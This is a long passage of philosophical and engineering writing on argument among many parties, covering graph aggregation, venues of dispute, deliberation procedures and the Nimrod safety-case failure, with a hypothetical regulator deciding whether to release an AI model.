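A group can combine its members' evaluations in two main ways. It can combine the sets of arguments that members accept, or it can combine their argument graphs, which show which arguments attack which, and then work out which arguments survive. Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday review this research in a 2017 survey, *Collective Argumentation*.

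*On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues, 2007) shows why voting on accepted arguments can waste information. In its example, one agent rejects an argument because of an objection, and another agent has never heard of the argument but knows a reply to the objection. The argument cannot win a vote, because the only agent who knows it rejects it. But if the two agents merge their graphs, the reply can defend the argument.

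Combining graphs has its own difficulties. Suppose D, R and U are discussing whether D should release M at all. All three know D's case for release (*a*), K's objection that ten testers got through (*b*) and R's reply about monitoring (*c*). They also know a new reply to *b*, that the testers learned nothing a real attacker could use (*f*).

D thinks *f* answers *b*, R thinks *c* answers *b*, and U does not think ten successes count against release. All three therefore accept *a*. They then decide by majority which attacks to include in a joint graph.

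| Attack | D | R | U | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* attacks *a* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *f* attacks *b* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *c* attacks *b* | No | Yes | No | No |

The joint graph contains the objection but neither of the replies, so it rejects the one argument that everybody accepts.

Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, proved that this is a general problem. Suppose that all the parties consider the same set of at least four arguments, and that a rule combines their graphs into a joint graph. The rule includes every attack that all of them report, includes no attack that none of them reports, and decides on each attack based only on who reports it. If the rule also guarantees that an argument accepted in every party's graph is accepted in the joint graph, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies one particular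 party's graph. The theorem holds for the grounded extension and for five other standard ways of working out which arguments are accepted.

They also found a rule that preserves a slightly weaker kind of agreement. The nomination rule puts an attack in the joint graph if at least one party reports it. In the example, the joint graph then contains *b*'s attack on *a* and both replies, so *a* survives. A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and together answer every attack on any of them. Under the nomination rule, a set that is admissible in every party's graph is also admissible in the joint graph. Here *a*, *c* and *f* form such a set for all three parties. With four or more arguments, the nomination rule is the only one that offers this guarantee, meets the conditions above, treats all parties equally and never drops an attack because more parties report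 it.

This does not guarantee that a single argument accepted by every party will still be accepted once their graphs are combined. Suppose one party thinks that *y* attacks *x* and that *z* attacks *y*, so that *z* defends *x*. Another thinks that *z* attacks *y* and that *x* attacks *z*, but that nothing attacks *x*. Both accept *x*, but for incompatible reasons. The nomination rule combines their graphs into a circle in which *y* attacks *x*, *x* attacks *z* and *z* attacks *y*. Every argument in the circle is attacked, so the grounded extension does not contain *x*.

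Coste-Marquis and colleagues had already objected to accepting every attack that anyone reports. Under this rule, if one agent believes that an argument attacks another and 999 believe that it does not, the attack still goes into the joint graph. In the dispute over M, K could use the rule to add any objection to the graph, however poor, and would have to rely on someone else to nominate a reply. The rule is better suited to listing objections for someone to check than to reaching a final verdict.

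Their own method looks for the graph closest to all the parties' graphs. The distance between two graphs is the number of attacks to add or delete to turn one into the other, and an attack counts as half if a party is unsure about it. The group can minimise the total distance, which favours the majority, or the largest distance from any one party, which protects minorities better.

For D, R and U, both versions give the same graph as the majority vote. That graph is one change away from each party's own, and it still rejects *a*. Coste-Marquis and colleagues suggest that a group could also impose constraints on the result. If D, R and U consider only graphs in which *a* survives, their own three graphs tie for the smallest total distance. The constraint keeps the conclusion they share, but they still have no shared reason for it.

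Chen and Endriss point out that their theorem does not cover such methods, which do not decide on each attack separately, but that they can take far too long to compute. *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* compares existing methods and concludes that none seems fully satisfactory, though some of the requirements may be too strict. People often accept an argument for different reasons, so it may be unrealistic to expect one graph to preserve their agreement and also represent all their reasons fairly.

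### Does an argument need a winner?

All these difficulties come from trying to get a single verdict out of an argument among many parties. One reply is that the argument doesn't have to produce the verdict. Blair's conditions for public argument also include a separate procedure, such as a vote, for making the final decision. Before that, any member may give reasons both for and against any proposal, because the purpose is to show its merits and drawbacks.

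Lewiński describes several ways a polylogue can end. One position may turn out better than all the others, or several may have equal support. If the parties test each proposal with its own yes-or-no question, all may fail, or more than one may pass when the parties can carry out only one. He hopes for methods that would resolve such cases reasonably, rather than merely settle them by voting or adding up preferences.

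His worry is reasonable, because a group that expects to vote may not bother to argue well. The procedure also affects how members argue. Blair mentions the partners of a law firm who meet to divide the year's profits. If a majority decides, a partner can ignore colleagues whose votes she does not need, but if they need a consensus, she has to find a division that all of them can accept. So a group should consider how a procedure will affect the argument before choosing it, even if the argument does not determine the result.

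But an argument can achieve a lot without producing a winner. If someone proposed a fourth budget with a 6 per cent pay cut, 12 strike days and a deficit cut of €3 billion, the government's budget would be better on all three counts. The parties could discard the fourth budget whatever weight they gave each count, even if the other three still beat one another in a circle.

An argument about M could remove options in the same way and show what the remaining disagreement is about. Suppose D tries U's idea of checking where users work, and the check costs almost nothing. For the 100 attackers and 900 defenders in D's tests, the options might compare as follows:

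| Option | Attackers who get help | Defenders who get no help |
|---|---|---|
| Present safeguards | 10 | 90 |
| Present safeguards with the check | 5 | 40 |
| Looser safeguards for everyone | 20 | 30 |
| No release | 0 | 900 |

The check is better than the present safeguards in both columns, so D can no longer defend releasing M without it. Looser safeguards would help 10 more defenders than the check would, but also 15 more attackers. Anyone who thinks helping an attacker is at least as bad as turning away a defender should therefore prefer the check.

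That leaves the check and K's proposal to withhold M. Withholding M would stop five more attackers than the check would, but leave 860 more defenders without help. K's proposal is better only if helping one attacker is worse than turning away 172 defenders. The real number might be quite different, because actual users may not include nine defenders for every attacker. R would still have to decide whether to add monitoring, but K and D now know what they disagree about, and they can look for evidence on how much damage an attacker does and how easily defenders can get help elsewhere.

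If the evidence does not settle the matter, R has the authority to decide. R can say how much weight it gives to each kind of harm, and K can challenge that judgement. If R chooses to release M with the check, D has permission to go ahead, but R's decision does not prove K wrong.

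## Where the argument takes place

R's decision settles what D may do with M, but the argument can continue. K could ask a court to overturn the decision, write to a newspaper, or persuade a member of parliament to call for an inquiry. A judge might ask only whether R followed the law, while the newspaper's readers might ask only whether they are in danger. The last of the six assumptions is that an argument has only one venue, meaning a place or format with its own rules.

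Aakhus and Lewiński trace this assumption to the law court, which theorists since Aristotle have used as a model. A court has a fixed location, a fixed set of participants and rules that everyone can know beforehand. Pragma-dialecticians recognise that rules differ between settings and take this into account when they judge a move. Aakhus and Lewiński object that this still treats the setting as a stable background. Arguers also choose their setting and try to alter it, as Shell did when it answered its critics in paid newspaper space.

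### Argument as repair

Aakhus and Lewiński build on the work of the communication scholars Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs, who see argument as a way of managing disagreement when some other activity runs into trouble. If two neighbours share a driveway and one blocks it, they argue so that both can use it again. *Argumentation In The Context Of Mediation Activity* (2010) applies this idea to mediation. People spend much of a session exchanging information, clarifying and negotiating, and they argue when something in the session needs repair.

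Jackson's term "disagreement space" covers everything in what people say or do that others could call into question. Suppose a man parks across his neighbour's driveway and says, "I'll only be a minute." She can doubt that it will be a minute, or ask what gives him the right to block the driveway. She could ask this even if he had said nothing, because parking there implies that he thinks he's allowed to. Aakhus and Lewiński give the examples of a crowded aeroplane, a noisy highway and an oil rig that leaks into the sea.

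A party can therefore have a position to defend even if it never stated one. If D released M without publishing a safety case, R could still ask D to defend the implied claim that M was safe enough to release. D should be free to correct a wrong reading of its actions, as Lauren could correct Niko's reading of her remark.

Under this idea, an argument can involve more than two people and more than one place. Aakhus and Lewiński follow an argument as it spreads by asking who (players) said what (positions) and where (places).

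### The oil train at Casselton

They apply these questions to a dispute about fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock at high pressure. Fracking helped raise American oil production by half between 2008 and 2013. Many of the new oilfields had no pipelines, so producers turned to the railways, which carried about 400,000 carloads of crude oil in 2013, up from 9,500 in 2008. In July 2013, an oil train exploded in Quebec and killed 47 people. On 30 December, a 106-car oil train hit a derailed grain train outside Casselton, North Dakota. The crash punctured 18 oil cars and started a huge fire that led residents to flee the town.

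Aakhus and Lewiński work from Clifford Krauss and Jad Mouawad's *New York Times* article of 25 January 2014 about the aftermath. The reporters begin with a contest between oil producers and their critics, but then quote people who fit neither group neatly.

The accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board and the regulators, for example, both put pressure on the industry. Aakhus and Lewiński say that the investigators argue about what caused an accident and who was to blame, whereas the regulators argue about what the rules should be. This affects what counts as a good answer. According to the article, the tank cars had not caused any of the accidents, but they had failed to contain the oil. A car owner could cite the first fact when asked what caused a crash, but it would not show that the cars were strong enough. The two roles overlap more than Aakhus and Lewiński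 suggest, however. Safety officials had warned for more than two decades that these cars were unsuitable for flammable cargo, and after Casselton they urged the regulators to tighten the standards.

The industry was also divided. In November 2013 the Association of American Railroads, which represents railway companies, said it would support a rule requiring owners to refit 92,000 tank cars or phase them out "aggressively". Three weeks before the Casselton crash, the Railway Supply Institute, which represents freight car owners, told regulators that the existing cars already gave substantial protection and suggested minor changes over ten years. Cost may explain part of the disagreement, since the institute's members own cars that would need refitting. Both groups had resisted refitting the existing cars in 2011, so they were one party on this question until the railways changed their position.

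Kerry Radermacher, who owns a café in Casselton, told the reporters that most people there wanted to slow down both oil production and the trains. Her report is the only evidence for the residents' position. The state's governor, Jack Dalrymple, said the first priority was better tank cars. Even a perfect tank car would not satisfy someone who wants less oil produced, though an analyst could group them both as critics.

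Aakhus and Lewiński pick out five venues:

| Venue | Who took part | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Radermacher's café | Residents | They met for gossip and caramel rolls, half a mile from the crash |
| A closed meeting | Railway executives, the transportation secretary and regulators | The executives promised to look for ways to make oil trains safer, such as slowing or rerouting them |
| A private negotiation | The American Petroleum Institute and regulators | The institute promised to share test data on the oil that it regarded as proprietary |
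| A firefighter's home | The assistant fire chief and his wife | She suggested selling the house and moving |
| The newspaper | The reporters, the people they quoted and their readers | Several groups' views appeared side by side |

The count of five venues is debatable. The reporters say the petroleum institute made its promise after "the recent meeting with regulators", which may be the closed meeting in the second row. The car owners' statement to regulators could count as another venue. Whatever the number, no single venue contained the whole dispute. The closed meeting included the people with the power to slow the trains but, as far as the article shows, not the residents who wanted them slowed.

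The venue can also affect whether a move is reasonable. Suppose a reporter asks the petroleum institute for its test data, and the institute replies that the data are commercially secret. That may be a fair reason not to print them in a newspaper, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from regulators in a closed meeting, if the regulators can keep secrets.

A pragma-dialectician can accept this and judge each reply by the rules of the venue where the institute gave it. This works as long as the venue stays the same. But if the institute insists on moving the discussion from an open hearing to a closed meeting, the residents lose the chance to ask questions. An analyst who looks at each venue separately may find nothing wrong in either, since the institute may answer every question it is asked in the closed meeting.

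### Choosing, changing and creating venues

Aakhus and Lewiński describe three things arguers do with venues. In "venue shopping", they look for the existing venue that suits them best. In the dispute over M, K might take a complaint to a court that has been strict with other developers. In "venue entrepreneurship", arguers try to change a venue's rules in their favour. D might ask R to change its rules and accept test results in confidence. In "venue creation", arguers set up a new venue. U might create a public website where anyone could report a harmless request that M had refused.

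These three strategies are easy to recognise elsewhere, but the Casselton article is thin evidence for any of them, and a single news story cannot establish who used them there or why. Aakhus and Lewiński suggest that industry and government may have preferred a private meeting to formal judicial proceedings, but the reporters do not say why the executives met the regulators. They mention a possible case of entrepreneurship, in which an industry representative worked with government on a site where the industry would control the release of its own information. The reporters mention the promise to share test data, but no such site. Aakhus and Lewiński call venue creation "less apparent" in the article, then soon afterwards say it is evident in the case. In an earlier version of their analysis, *Toward Polylogical Analysis Of Argumentation* (2014), they wrote only that further background might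 reveal it.

The ancient Greek rhetorician Hermagoras included an objection to the venue among his four lines of defence against an accusation. A man accused of stealing a horse could say that he never took it, that he only borrowed it, that he needed it to fetch a doctor, or that this court had no right to try him. Hermagoras put the objection to the court last, and the historian George Kennedy thinks he regarded it as a last resort and rather petty. Another scholar, Antoine Braet, considers the objection very powerful today.

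Aakhus and Lewiński separate petty objections, such as a murderer's quibbles about the judge's competence, from serious arguments about where to settle a case, but they do not explain how to tell the two apart. One test is whether a different venue would let in evidence or objectors that the present one keeps out. By this test, it would be a serious objection if K complained that a closed hearing hides how ten testers playing attackers got help from M, while a complaint that the hearing was on an inconvenient day would be petty unless the date kept someone from taking part.

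The larger problem is that Aakhus and Lewiński have no standard for judging a polylogue as a whole. They can describe how the argument about oil trains spread, but they do not say whether the car owners defended their position well or whether the closed meeting was a reasonable place to discuss it. They reject ignoring the differences between polylogues and two-party arguments, but they are undecided whether to extend the existing theories or build a new one, and say that either might be fruitful.

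### Designing a procedure

If arguers can change a venue to gain an advantage, someone can also design one to help people argue well. Lewiński and Aakhus (2023), in *Prescriptive Design of Polylogues*, treat designing a polylogue as deliberate work organised around the question "what disagreement(s) to have (if any)?" They add that people can contest the design itself. *Argumentation Design* (2025) counts both participation formats and ways of arranging claims and reasons as techniques of arguing.

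*Disputation by Design* (Jackson 1997) offers a method for improving how people argue. The designer studies how people actually argue, compares this with an ideal such as the critical discussion, looks for features of the setting that might explain the gap, and proposes a change. These features include how people get a turn to speak, who has authority, and what happens when the discussion gets stuck.

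A good design for argument may involve only two people. Jackson describes a teaching method used by the physicist Eric Mazur. Students think about a problem in silence, commit to an answer and try to convince a partner, and can then change their answer. Mazur reported that students almost never switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The method depends on disagreement, so it fails if the problem is so easy or so hard that everyone gives the same answer.

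Jackson's test case was an internet newsgroup about unidentified objects over Arizona. Anyone could post anything, so abuse and trivial complaints appeared alongside serious objections. Software sorted the messages by date, which made it hard to see which message each one answered, and people copied long chains of earlier messages into their replies. She wrote a program that attached each reply to the point it answered. She also suggested asking contributors, before they posted, whether anyone would disagree with their argument and whether accepting it would affect a person's overall position. If they answered no, they would see a warning that the point was probably irrelevant.

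Jackson admits that these questions would not stop someone determined to be abusive, but they leave the forum open to everyone, which a moderator or filter might not. She does not report testing them. She also considers dropping individual messages and letting people build the case for each side together, because it "does not matter who said what" when the aim is to resolve the disagreement. Who made a single claim often has no bearing on its merits. But without names, nobody could have noticed that Carla defended her prize candidate by two incompatible standards, or asked D which of two conflicting promises it meant to keep.

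Robert's Rules, mediation and online deliberation differ considerably in who may speak, on what and in what order. The table describes typical arrangements.

| Procedure | Who may speak | On what | In what order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert's Rules | Members, once the chair recognises them | The motion under debate | Speakers for and against take turns |
| Mediation at a Californian programme | Mainly the two disputants and the mediators | Each disputant's story, then possible solutions | The complainant, the respondent, then a discussion |
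| Stanford Online Deliberation Platform | Everyone in a small group | The current item on a set agenda | A queue, with up to 45 seconds per turn |

### Robert's Rules

Henry Martyn Robert, an American army officer, published his manual on running meetings in 1876 after losing control of a church meeting. According to Participedia's *Robert's Rules of Order*, a member proposes a motion and another must second it, which means only that the seconder thinks it deserves debate. The chair keeps order and rarely votes or speaks on the substance. Members can send a motion to a committee for freer discussion, or reconsider it after a vote.

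These rules stop a loud majority from taking all the time, but they also make it hard to answer someone directly. A member who has just spoken may have to wait until others have had their turn, and by then the discussion may have moved on. The rules are also long and complicated, which gives experienced members an advantage over newcomers. The tenth edition has 704 pages, and some organisations hold competitions in applying them.

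Robert's Rules, which Sylvan had in mind for polylogues, allow many speakers, but a debate on a motion has only two sides. An assembly can consider D's, R's and U's terms for releasing M only as separate motions or amendments. If each set of terms would lose a majority vote to another, the order of the votes can decide the result, as with the three budgets.

### Mediation

In 1987 the sociologist Angela Garcia recorded nine hearings at a county programme for disputes that might otherwise have gone to a small claims court. *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing* (Garcia 1991) compares these hearings with ordinary quarrels, in which an accusation calls for an immediate denial because silence can look like guilt. The denial provokes the accuser to repeat the charge. On a tape played at one hearing, a man accuses his ex-wife over a rude comment on a support cheque, and within a few turns they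 are both shouting.

The mediators prevented this by controlling the turns. The complainant told the whole story first, and the respondent could not interrupt. By the time the respondent spoke, the complainant had made several accusations, and the respondent could answer some and skip the rest. Garcia argues that this is one way mediation lets people discuss a dispute and reach agreement with little arguing.

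In a critical discussion, leaving an accusation unanswered would look like evading the burden of proof. In mediation between two neighbours, it may be the kindest choice if they want to live in peace and can agree about the future without settling who started the trouble. Allowing it would be a poor rule for reviewing a safety case. If D could leave K's question about the ten attackers unanswered, the hearing might be calmer, but R would know less about M.

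The mediator's idea of the task affects the argument, even with the same people in the same room. In *What Mediators Do with Words*, Jacobs and Aakhus studied 41 sessions and found that mediators worked with three models: critical discussion, bargaining and therapy. If two neighbours were arguing about a barking dog, for instance, the mediator could, depending on the model, ask which nights it barked, what each neighbour would give up for a settlement, or how the noise had affected their relationship. According to Jacobs and Aakhus, the mediator's model shapes the substance, direction and outcome of the session.

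### Online deliberation

On the Stanford platform, software does most of the chairing. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong designed it for groups of 8 to 15 people who talk by video and do not have to reach agreement (*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, 2026). More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a typical session, as described in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), the agenda has three to six items, each with balanced arguments for and against some proposals. People join a visible queue to speak, and the group moves to the next item when a majority agrees or time runs out.

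The software can also privately encourage a quiet participant to speak, and may suggest an argument that the group has hardly discussed. This could help in a debate like Ida's, where one person's silence changed the result. But drawing suggestions from a list also gives influence to whoever wrote the list. If the organisers left out the idea of checking where M's users work, the software could not suggest it, though a participant might still think of it.

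Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This is good evidence that this kind of discussion can change people's minds without a human moderator. It does not show whether participants answered one another's objections equally well, since people can change their minds for bad reasons.

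Other designs restrict replies more severely. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes how the platforms Pol.is and deliberation.io limit the number of contributions per user and disable direct replies, to discourage hostile exchanges. This may bring out positions that people would be afraid to express in a quarrel. But if U posted that M's safeguards were too strict, D could not reply there to explain why it had chosen them. A regulator could use such a platform to find out which positions exist, then test them in another venue.

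### Correctness and participation

Each of these rules affects both who takes part and how good the result is. Zenker, van Laar and colleagues (2023) examine the relation between these two aims in *Norms of Public Argumentation and the Ideals of Correctness and Participation*. They use "correctness" for whatever makes a decision good, such as truth, fairness or a sound procedure. "Participation" means including the people whom a policy affects or who are partly responsible for it, and encouraging them to express their opinions and concerns.

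The two aims support each other when different people have different relevant information. For example, U knows which harmless requests M refuses, and D may not find out if U doesn't take part. The aims conflict when new participants are badly informed, biased or inclined to follow the crowd.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Zenker and colleagues discuss, describes both effects for a vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority in a group of three is then right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the figures fall to about 35 and 2 per cent. So adding voters helps only if each is right more than half the time.

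Discussion can improve the voters' judgement before they vote. Zenker and colleagues also cite evidence from deliberative polls, the format the Stanford platform was designed for, that discussion can bring people closer to ranking the options along a common spectrum. When everyone's ranking fits such a spectrum, majority votes do not produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But discussion can also make people defer to one another, so that their judgements lose the independence the theorem requires.

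Zenker and colleagues don recommend a single balance between the two aims. They call both sources of political legitimacy, but they also say that participation is subordinate because it is a means to a correct outcome. If it were only a means, R would lose nothing by excluding people who were likely to be wrong. But Zenker and colleagues note that people resent decisions made without them, and that the experts who made those decisions lose authority. They also think participants must have some control over the procedure, including a chance to argue about its rules.

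R could strike a different balance for each question about M. It takes skill to interpret the test results that show whether M gives novices serious help with cyberattacks, so R might hold a small hearing on that question with D, E, K and some other specialists. The terms of release also depend on how much weight to give to missed attackers and rejected defenders. That is not a matter for specialists alone, so R has good reason to open the hearing on those terms to anyone M may affect. R might have to close part of the small hearing so that attackers do not learn how the testers got past the safeguards. R could announce the closure in advance and let K challenge it in the open hearing, where R would have to explain why publishing the details was more dangerous than keeping them from M's critics.

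## Two-party models of safety-case review and the Nimrod aircraft

R's small hearing on the claim about novices would resemble how safety engineers already review safety cases. In July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, described safety cases as "part of a continuing dialogue between the operator and a regulatory body". The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, quotes him in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. Cullen's dialogue has two parties, an operator that argues its platform is safe enough and a regulator that decides whether the argument is good.

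In 2008 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, pointed out that the person who builds a safety case and the person who challenges its assumptions need different skills. He thought the challenger was too often missing. Engineers have tried to fill that role by giving reviewers better questions to ask.

### Reviewing a safety case as a game

Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, describe ten common patterns of safety argument, such as arguments from testing or from past accident records, and list critical questions for each. In the most general pattern, the developer argues that a system is acceptably safe because all its identified hazards have been dealt with. The reviewer should then ask whether the list of hazards is complete, whether it describes each hazard accurately, and whether each is adequately controlled.

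An accident at Warsaw in September 1993 shows why the first question matters. The software of a Lufthansa Airbus kept the brakes off until both wheels were on the ground, because braking in the air can be dangerous. During a thunderstorm, a crosswind tilted the plane so that it landed on one wheel. The brakes did not work for about nine seconds, and the plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The designers had overlooked the hazard of braking too late.

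Yuan and Kelly want developers and reviewers to use such questions in a dialogue game, a protocol of the kind that Prakken reviews. Software would record the exchange, which could later serve as evidence of the review, and might also advise participants on what to ask next. Their 2011 paper is a plan for the game and does not fix a list of moves. They had not yet run the planned trials with engineers and assessors.

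A review might go as follows, using only the ordinary moves of a persuasion protocol. The developer claims that a fuel leak is improbable. The reviewer asks why, and the developer cites past records. The reviewer then asks one of the critical questions about arguments from past records, and the developer must answer it or withdraw the claim.

Yuan and Kelly apply five such questions to a claim from the safety case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The claim was that in-service data showed that fuel leaks were improbable. They take the replies from a later inquiry.

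| Critical question | What a critic could have replied |
|---|---|
| Is the source credible? | The incident database might not include every minor leak |
| Do other sources agree with it? | Maintenance staff thought leaks were far more frequent |
| Does the figure really deserve the label "improbable"? | Putting a number on a risk is no substitute for engineering judgement |
| Will the future resemble the past? | Something that has never happened may still happen |
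| Has anything changed since the records began? | Engineers had modified the Nimrod so that it could refuel in flight |

The method makes clear who has to answer what. A reviewer can ask any of the five questions without having a rival theory of fuel leaks, and once a question is recorded, everyone can see whether the developer has answered it. Under Johnson's rule about serious objections, the developer could have ignored such questions.

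The Nimrod example doesn't show that the questions would have worked at the time, however, because the replies come from an inquiry held after the accident. Asking the questions also takes skilled people. In a later paper, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues note that people still review safety arguments by hand and that the expertise is expensive. They propose software that would find some of the bad reasoning automatically. But even a perfect list of questions helps only if someone thinks it is their job to ask them.

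### Three organisations and one safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but *Normalisation of Deviance*, a review in the London Review of Books, says his conclusions left no doubt about his independence.

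In the Review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturers had created this danger by fitting the pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

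The safety case should have caught this. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000. Three organisations shared the work:

| Organisation | Its part | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified" |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Was BAE's customer, and carried out the third phase | Did not read BAE's reports carefully, signed off the work and then judged the remaining hazards itself |
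| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Was the independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |

The two groups overlap, so together they make up less than 70% of the hazards. H73, the risk of a fire around the hot pipe, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ's representative at the critical meeting had not been properly briefed, and QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions at these meetings. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. It had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit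 the case, although its own plan should have ensured this. Both QinetiQ and the project team nevertheless signed off BAE's work.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team had another chance when it went through the outstanding hazards after the sign-off, but it classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the team's safety manager assessed hazards himself in what the Review called a "slapdash" way, and did not alert his superiors when he realised he had overlooked important issues. But the Review also said he should never have been left to manage the project with so little guidance.

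BAE Systems accepted part of the criticism in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). It acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, took full responsibility for them and apologised.

### Who was supposed to object?

BAE had the burden of proof at first, because it wrote the case. Each hazard it left open was a gap in that case, since nobody can argue that all the identified hazards are under control while 40 per cent of them await further work. When the project team took over the third phase, it also took over the burden of proof for the remaining hazards. It made its own claim about the fire risk by calling H73 tolerable. As the customer, the team had been one of BAE's critics, but it was now a co-author, which left QinetiQ as the only critic of the whole case.

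Dividing the burden can work. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority explains that this is possible because airlines operate in stable and well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do many different and often dangerous jobs, so facts about how an aircraft is used can easily be left out of every party's argument.

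Neither the project team nor QinetiQ did its job of questioning BAE's safety case. Haddon-Cave criticises the project team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer" and QinetiQ for never clarifying its role. A pragma-dialectician would say that the parties had not completed the opening stage, in which they decide who will defend and who will question.

This failure is hard to miss when there are only two parties. If Wilma never questions Bob, both know that nobody has tested his claim. But a third party allows each to suppose that another is doing the testing. The project team could assume that QinetiQ, its independent adviser, had read the reports. QinetiQ could assume that the project team had read what it was paying for, and BAE could expect one or the other to object if the work was not good enough. This is an inference, since Haddon-Cave's summary does not quote anyone reasoning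 this way, but it fits his remark that the project team "outsourced its thinking" and his recommendation that the ministry address flaws in the "bilateral and triangular relationships" among the three.

The signatures made such assumptions easier to make. A signature works like a concession, and others naturally take it to mean that the critic has considered the reasons. The project team could take QinetiQ's signature to mean that an independent expert was satisfied, and BAE could take it to mean that there were no more questions to answer. Neither could tell from the signature that QinetiQ had not read the reports.

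Engineers face a similar problem with backup parts. Yuan and Kelly warn that a backup adds safety only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. The Ariane 5 rocket's backup software was a copy of its main software and behaved identically. A second reviewer can be a poor backup too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reviewer who reads a report has an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in it.

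| Reviewers | Chance that nobody finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| One, who reads every report | 20% |
| Two, who both read every report | 4% |
| Two, who each read a random half of the reports | 36% |
| Two, who both read the same half | 52% |

The table assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes when both have read a report. Two reviewers who rely on each other can therefore do worse than one who knows nobody else will check the report.

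### Would one good reviewer have been enough?

A defender of the two-party model can reply, with good reason, that the Nimrod case needed only a competent critic. A careful reader of BAE's reports would have seen that much of the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave believes that if people had drawn up the safety case with proper skill, care and attention, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

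The three organisations all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and nobody argued against this. Since they did not defend distinct positions, they were not having a polylogue. The case therefore can't show that two-party rules give wrong verdicts when there are three positions.

Some errors would have been hard to find by reading, however. The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that were false:

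- The crew used the hot pipe only when starting the engines. In fact it was routinely hot throughout the flight, because it also supplied an air-conditioning system.
- A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the pipe. The area had neither.
- A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. In fact couplings were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006.

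If the last figure was meant to cover all the couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. A reviewer could have noticed this only by learning how often the couplings leaked. The maintenance staff knew that, and the aircrew knew when the pipe was in use. Haddon-Cave says that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped draw up the case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave access to the whole case.

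A defender of the two-party model can say that a competent reviewer would have gone to Kinloss and asked the aircrew and maintainers. They would then be witnesses, and the argument would still be between BAE and its reviewer. This is a good answer about the leaks, because the second critical question in Yuan and Kelly's list would lead a reviewer to look for other sources. It is weaker for the fire suppression system, because a reviewer needs some reason to doubt a plain statement about what is in an aircraft and may have time to check only a few such statements. Someone who had worked in that part of the aircraft could have corrected the statement on first reading it, without being asked.

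Like Damon, who saw the dog jump into the van, the maintainers had information that the official participants lacked. They needed a chance to read the case and a right to object to it. They would not have formed a third side, because they would have joined QinetiQ in doubting BAE's claim. The two roles of the critical discussion would have been enough for discussing whether the Nimrod was safe, provided that people other than those hired as critics could also take that role. If the critics had won, the next question would have been what to do. Some might have wanted to ground the fleet, others to stop refuelling in the air or to redesign the pipe, and these are contrary positions.

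Another explanation is lack of money. Between 1998 and 2006 the Ministry of Defence went through cuts and repeated reorganisation, and the branch that supported its aircraft had to reduce its costs by 20 per cent in five years. Haddon-Cave thinks this made it harder for the project team to do its job and weakened the oversight it received. It may well explain why a junior person was left alone with the hazards, but it less obviously excuses an adviser who signed without reading or a manufacturer that concealed how much it had left undone. This explanation is compatible with the two-party one, since a good reviewer also costs money.

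Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for ways an aircraft might be unsafe instead of trying to prove a conclusion they already believed. He also wanted aircrew and maintainers to play a major part in writing them. Both changes would have helped with the Nimrod. But he also proposed that the regulator or the armed services should write the cases, and that the regulator should own them. A regulator that writes a case is badly placed to criticise it, so this proposal would have brought in more knowledge but risked losing a critic.

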